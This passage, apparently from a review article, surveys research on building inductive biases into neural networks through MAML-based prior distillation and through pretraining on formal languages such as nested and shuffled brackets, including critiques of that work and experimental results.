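These weights can differ from the ones that fit all the tasks best on average. Suppose a model has one weight θ and two tasks, with losses of ½θ² and ¼(θ − 3)², and the learning rate is 1. Ordinary training on both tasks together ends at θ = 1. From there, one step on the first task reaches its minimum at 0, but one step on the second only reaches 2, where the loss is still 0.25. MAML starts at θ = 3 instead. One step on the first task still reaches 0, and the loss on the second task is already 0.

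McCoy and Griffiths trained a two-layer LSTM on 25,000 languages, with 10 to 200 training strings from each. Ordinary pretraining on the same languages worked substantially worse than MAML. Transformers also acquired the bias less well than LSTMs, probably because they are worse at some of the operations that define these languages.

### Results on formal languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths first tested the distilled network on 56 formal languages that it had not seen during meta-learning. They compared it with the Bayesian learner and with a standard network that had the same architecture and training procedure but random initial weights. Their F-score compares the 25 most probable strings of the language with those of the network. The standard network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the distilled network came close to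 the Bayesian learner. The distilled network learned each language in at most 2.5 minutes, whereas the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

The second test used 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which is more text than the Bayesian learner can handle. The formal languages had at most 10 symbols and the English text had 17,096, so the network needed new input and output layers. The table gives the perplexity on new text, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between.

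| Hidden units | Share of the text | Standard network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | all | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The first row shows the largest gain of any combination of size and data. With all the text, the difference is only 0.4 per cent, though it is consistent across 40 runs.

The evidence from grammar is more informative, because two of the effects on English match parts of the program. The distilled network usually handled repeated structures such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" better, as the part that repeats pieces would predict. On one set of plausible sentences, the two networks scored 73.3 and 73.2 per cent once McCoy and Griffiths left out the items on repetition. The synchrony part should make a network better at predicting repeated sentences, and the distilled network did predict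 a sentence better after an identical one.

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same approach to give networks a bias for learning simple concepts from few examples.

### Whether the network holds a prior

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network has acquired a prior at all. Well and two of the co-authors also worked on the description-length experiments of Abudy and colleagues, which put a prior directly into the objective. MAML only chooses the network's starting point. When the network then learns a new language, it minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which contains no term for the prior.

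Early stopping might supply the missing term, as it does in linear regression, by keeping the weights near their starting values. Well and colleagues answer that nobody has proved this for LSTMs learning formal languages, and that the resulting preference need not match the one in the program, which favours short definitions rather than nearby weights.

McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 passes through the data when there were 10 strings, and 15 when there were 100. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings. In some other languages, memorising the training data was enough to do well, because it contained nearly all the test strings.

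This is the strongest part of the critique. Any prior loses influence as new data arrive, so the small gain on the full English text doesn't count against distillation. But repeating the same ten strings adds no evidence, so a Bayesian learner would not change its conclusions.

Well and colleagues also replaced the F-score, which covers only common strings, with a test of counting. In the language aⁿbⁿ, a network that has seen n a's should predict the end of the string after exactly n b's. The Bayesian learner found the correct rule, so it would succeed for any n. One of the 40 distilled networks gave these results:

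| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1.00 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

A perfect F-score doesn't show that the network has learned the rule. The failures beyond n = 38 affect only about one string in five million, but the network trained on 1,000 strings also had a probability-weighted test loss 12 per cent above the optimum, and common strings count most in that average.

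The first row also contains evidence for distillation. After training on ten strings with at most four a's, the network could count to 51, and 10,000 times as much data didn't improve on this. Much of the counting ability therefore probably came from the initial weights. Giving the standard network the same test would show how much of it comes from distillation. The network seems to have learned an approximate counter that works over a limited range, which is useful but less than the program specifies.

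### Initial weights and architecture

If initial weights can carry a bias, architecture may matter less than it seems. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues tested this in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) with 430 meta-trained MLPs, CNNs, LSTMs and transformers. Their meta-learning method also learns a separate learning rate for each weight, so some of the effect they attribute to initial weights may come from the learning rates.

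The simplest task used 16 objects that differ in colour, shape, size and pattern. A random program generated rules about them, and the network had to learn a new rule from a few labelled objects. With ten examples and random initial weights, accuracy ranged from 78 to 86 per cent, depending on the architecture and whether the input was an image or a string of bits. After meta-learning, it ranged from 93.5 to 94.7 per cent, so architecture and input format made little difference.

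They remained larger on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and had to classify new examples of them, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Architecture | Random initial weights | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
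| MLP | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| CNN | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |

A meta-trained transformer outperformed a CNN with random initial weights, even though the CNN's filters suit images. But the transformer lost 34 points when it had only ancient alphabets to learn from, while the CNN lost 5. A bias in the architecture doesn't depend on the choice of meta-learning tasks.

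A learned bias can hurt performance when the generated tasks don't cover the real one. In a third task, the networks had to infer a function such as x mod 7 from noisy examples. After meta-training on odd moduli, all four architectures did fairly well on even ones. After meta-training on moduli from 1 to 20, they failed badly on moduli from 21 to 40. Even with examples covering every input, the meta-trained LSTM had a mean squared error of 92 on image inputs, while an LSTM with random initial weights had an error of 49 after ten training steps. The meta-trained LSTM kept fitting curves that looked like those of the smaller moduli, even though the examples contradicted them. It took only one training step on each task, so more steps might have helped.

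### Brackets before English

Meta-learning is difficult to use with large models because it requires training a separate copy of the model on every task. Most work on language models uses a simpler method: ordinary training on generated data, followed by training on text. Unlike MAML, this method does not explicitly optimise the model to learn each task quickly, so the generated data influence its bias less directly.

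Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, asked which formal languages are useful to train on before natural language. They expected a formal language to help if it has nested dependencies, as English sentences do, and if a transformer can learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. To judge the second property, they used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs a transformer can always carry out.

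They compared four languages:

- brackets of one kind, as in ((()))
- nested brackets of 64 kinds, as in ([{}])
- shuffled brackets of 64 kinds, which must all close but may cross, as in ([{])}
- strings repeated once, as in 123123

C-RASP can express the rules of only the first and third. For shuffled brackets, a separate count of each kind is enough, but nested brackets also require matching each closing bracket to the right opening one. Repeated strings have no nesting.

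Each model had 160 million parameters and trained on one of these languages before training on about 665 million tokens of web text. Starting with shuffled brackets gave the lowest loss on new text, followed by nested brackets of 64 kinds, and both gave lower loss than starting with the same kind of web text. Repeated strings didn't lower the loss, and random strings raised it. About 30 million tokens of shuffled brackets worked best, and longer training on them made the model worse at English.

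A model with 1 billion parameters reached its usual final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33 per cent fewer. Both amounts are very small for a model of this size, so the result doesn't establish how much a full training run would save.

The rule that every bracket must close seems to matter in itself. Hu and colleagues generated three sets of imitation data that matched the original bracket language's frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples but didn't follow this rule. All three worked less well than the original, though matching longer sequences helped more.

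### Other generated data and the layers that use it

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to data from other simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or simulating a stack. Different data improved different skills. In one test, a small transformer had to find the value for a given key among 30 key-value pairs. Its accuracy rose from 10 to 98 per cent after training on nested brackets.

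Larger models did better than with standard pretraining when generated data made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of their training data. They reached the same loss as models trained without generated data while using only 55 per cent as much English text, 67 per cent as much code and 86 per cent as much informal mathematics. Jiang and colleagues tested for these gains in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens.

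Shuffling the trained weights within each layer destroyed most of the benefit, even though it kept their sizes the same. A regulariser that made attention more selective didn't reproduce the benefit. The useful bias therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, which a penalty on their size can't specify.

To find where it resides, they transferred only the attention layers or only the MLP layers to the next stage and reset the rest. Attention layers mattered more for pure code, and MLP layers more for English. In the small models, transferring only some of the layers was sometimes much better than transferring all of them. After training on copied sequences, for example, the attention layers alone gave an accuracy on the key test 80 percentage points higher than the whole network, so the other layers had learned something that interfered.

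Hu and colleagues found a role for attention in English too. They identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the model's performance on shuffled brackets. After the whole model had trained on English, keeping only these heads worked better than keeping the other half or a random half. This doesn't contradict the result about MLP layers, because they removed only attention heads.

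### Stating, checking and changing the bias

A single 21-kilobyte Python file generates all the languages that McCoy and Griffiths used, so the intended prior is fully explicit. Readers can see in the code which structures the prior makes common, and they can run it to draw as many samples as they need. But the trained weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other network.

For formal languages, we can check the network against the correct rule, provided the test includes long and rare strings. English has no such rule, and the effect may not show up in the ordinary loss. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that using as little as 1 per cent of training tokens for a stack task improved small language models' F1 scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require combining several facts. Their perplexity was about the same as without the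 task.

In the same work, the gain from the stack task lasted through billions of tokens of text, but only if the task came first. Mixing the task into the text was far less effective, and adding it after pretraining gave no benefit. Together with the overfitting that Well and colleagues found, this suggests that whether the bias persists has to be measured for each kind of data and training schedule.

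Editing the program that generates the data also controls the prior less precisely than one might expect. Replacing the stack task with a queue task, which returns the first item stored instead of the last, didn't produce the same gains. Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between the amount of generated data and the improvement. Hu and colleagues found that 128 kinds of brackets worked better than 64, and that some types of grammatical judgement got worse even though the average improved. They found the best settings by trial, pretraining another language model each time.
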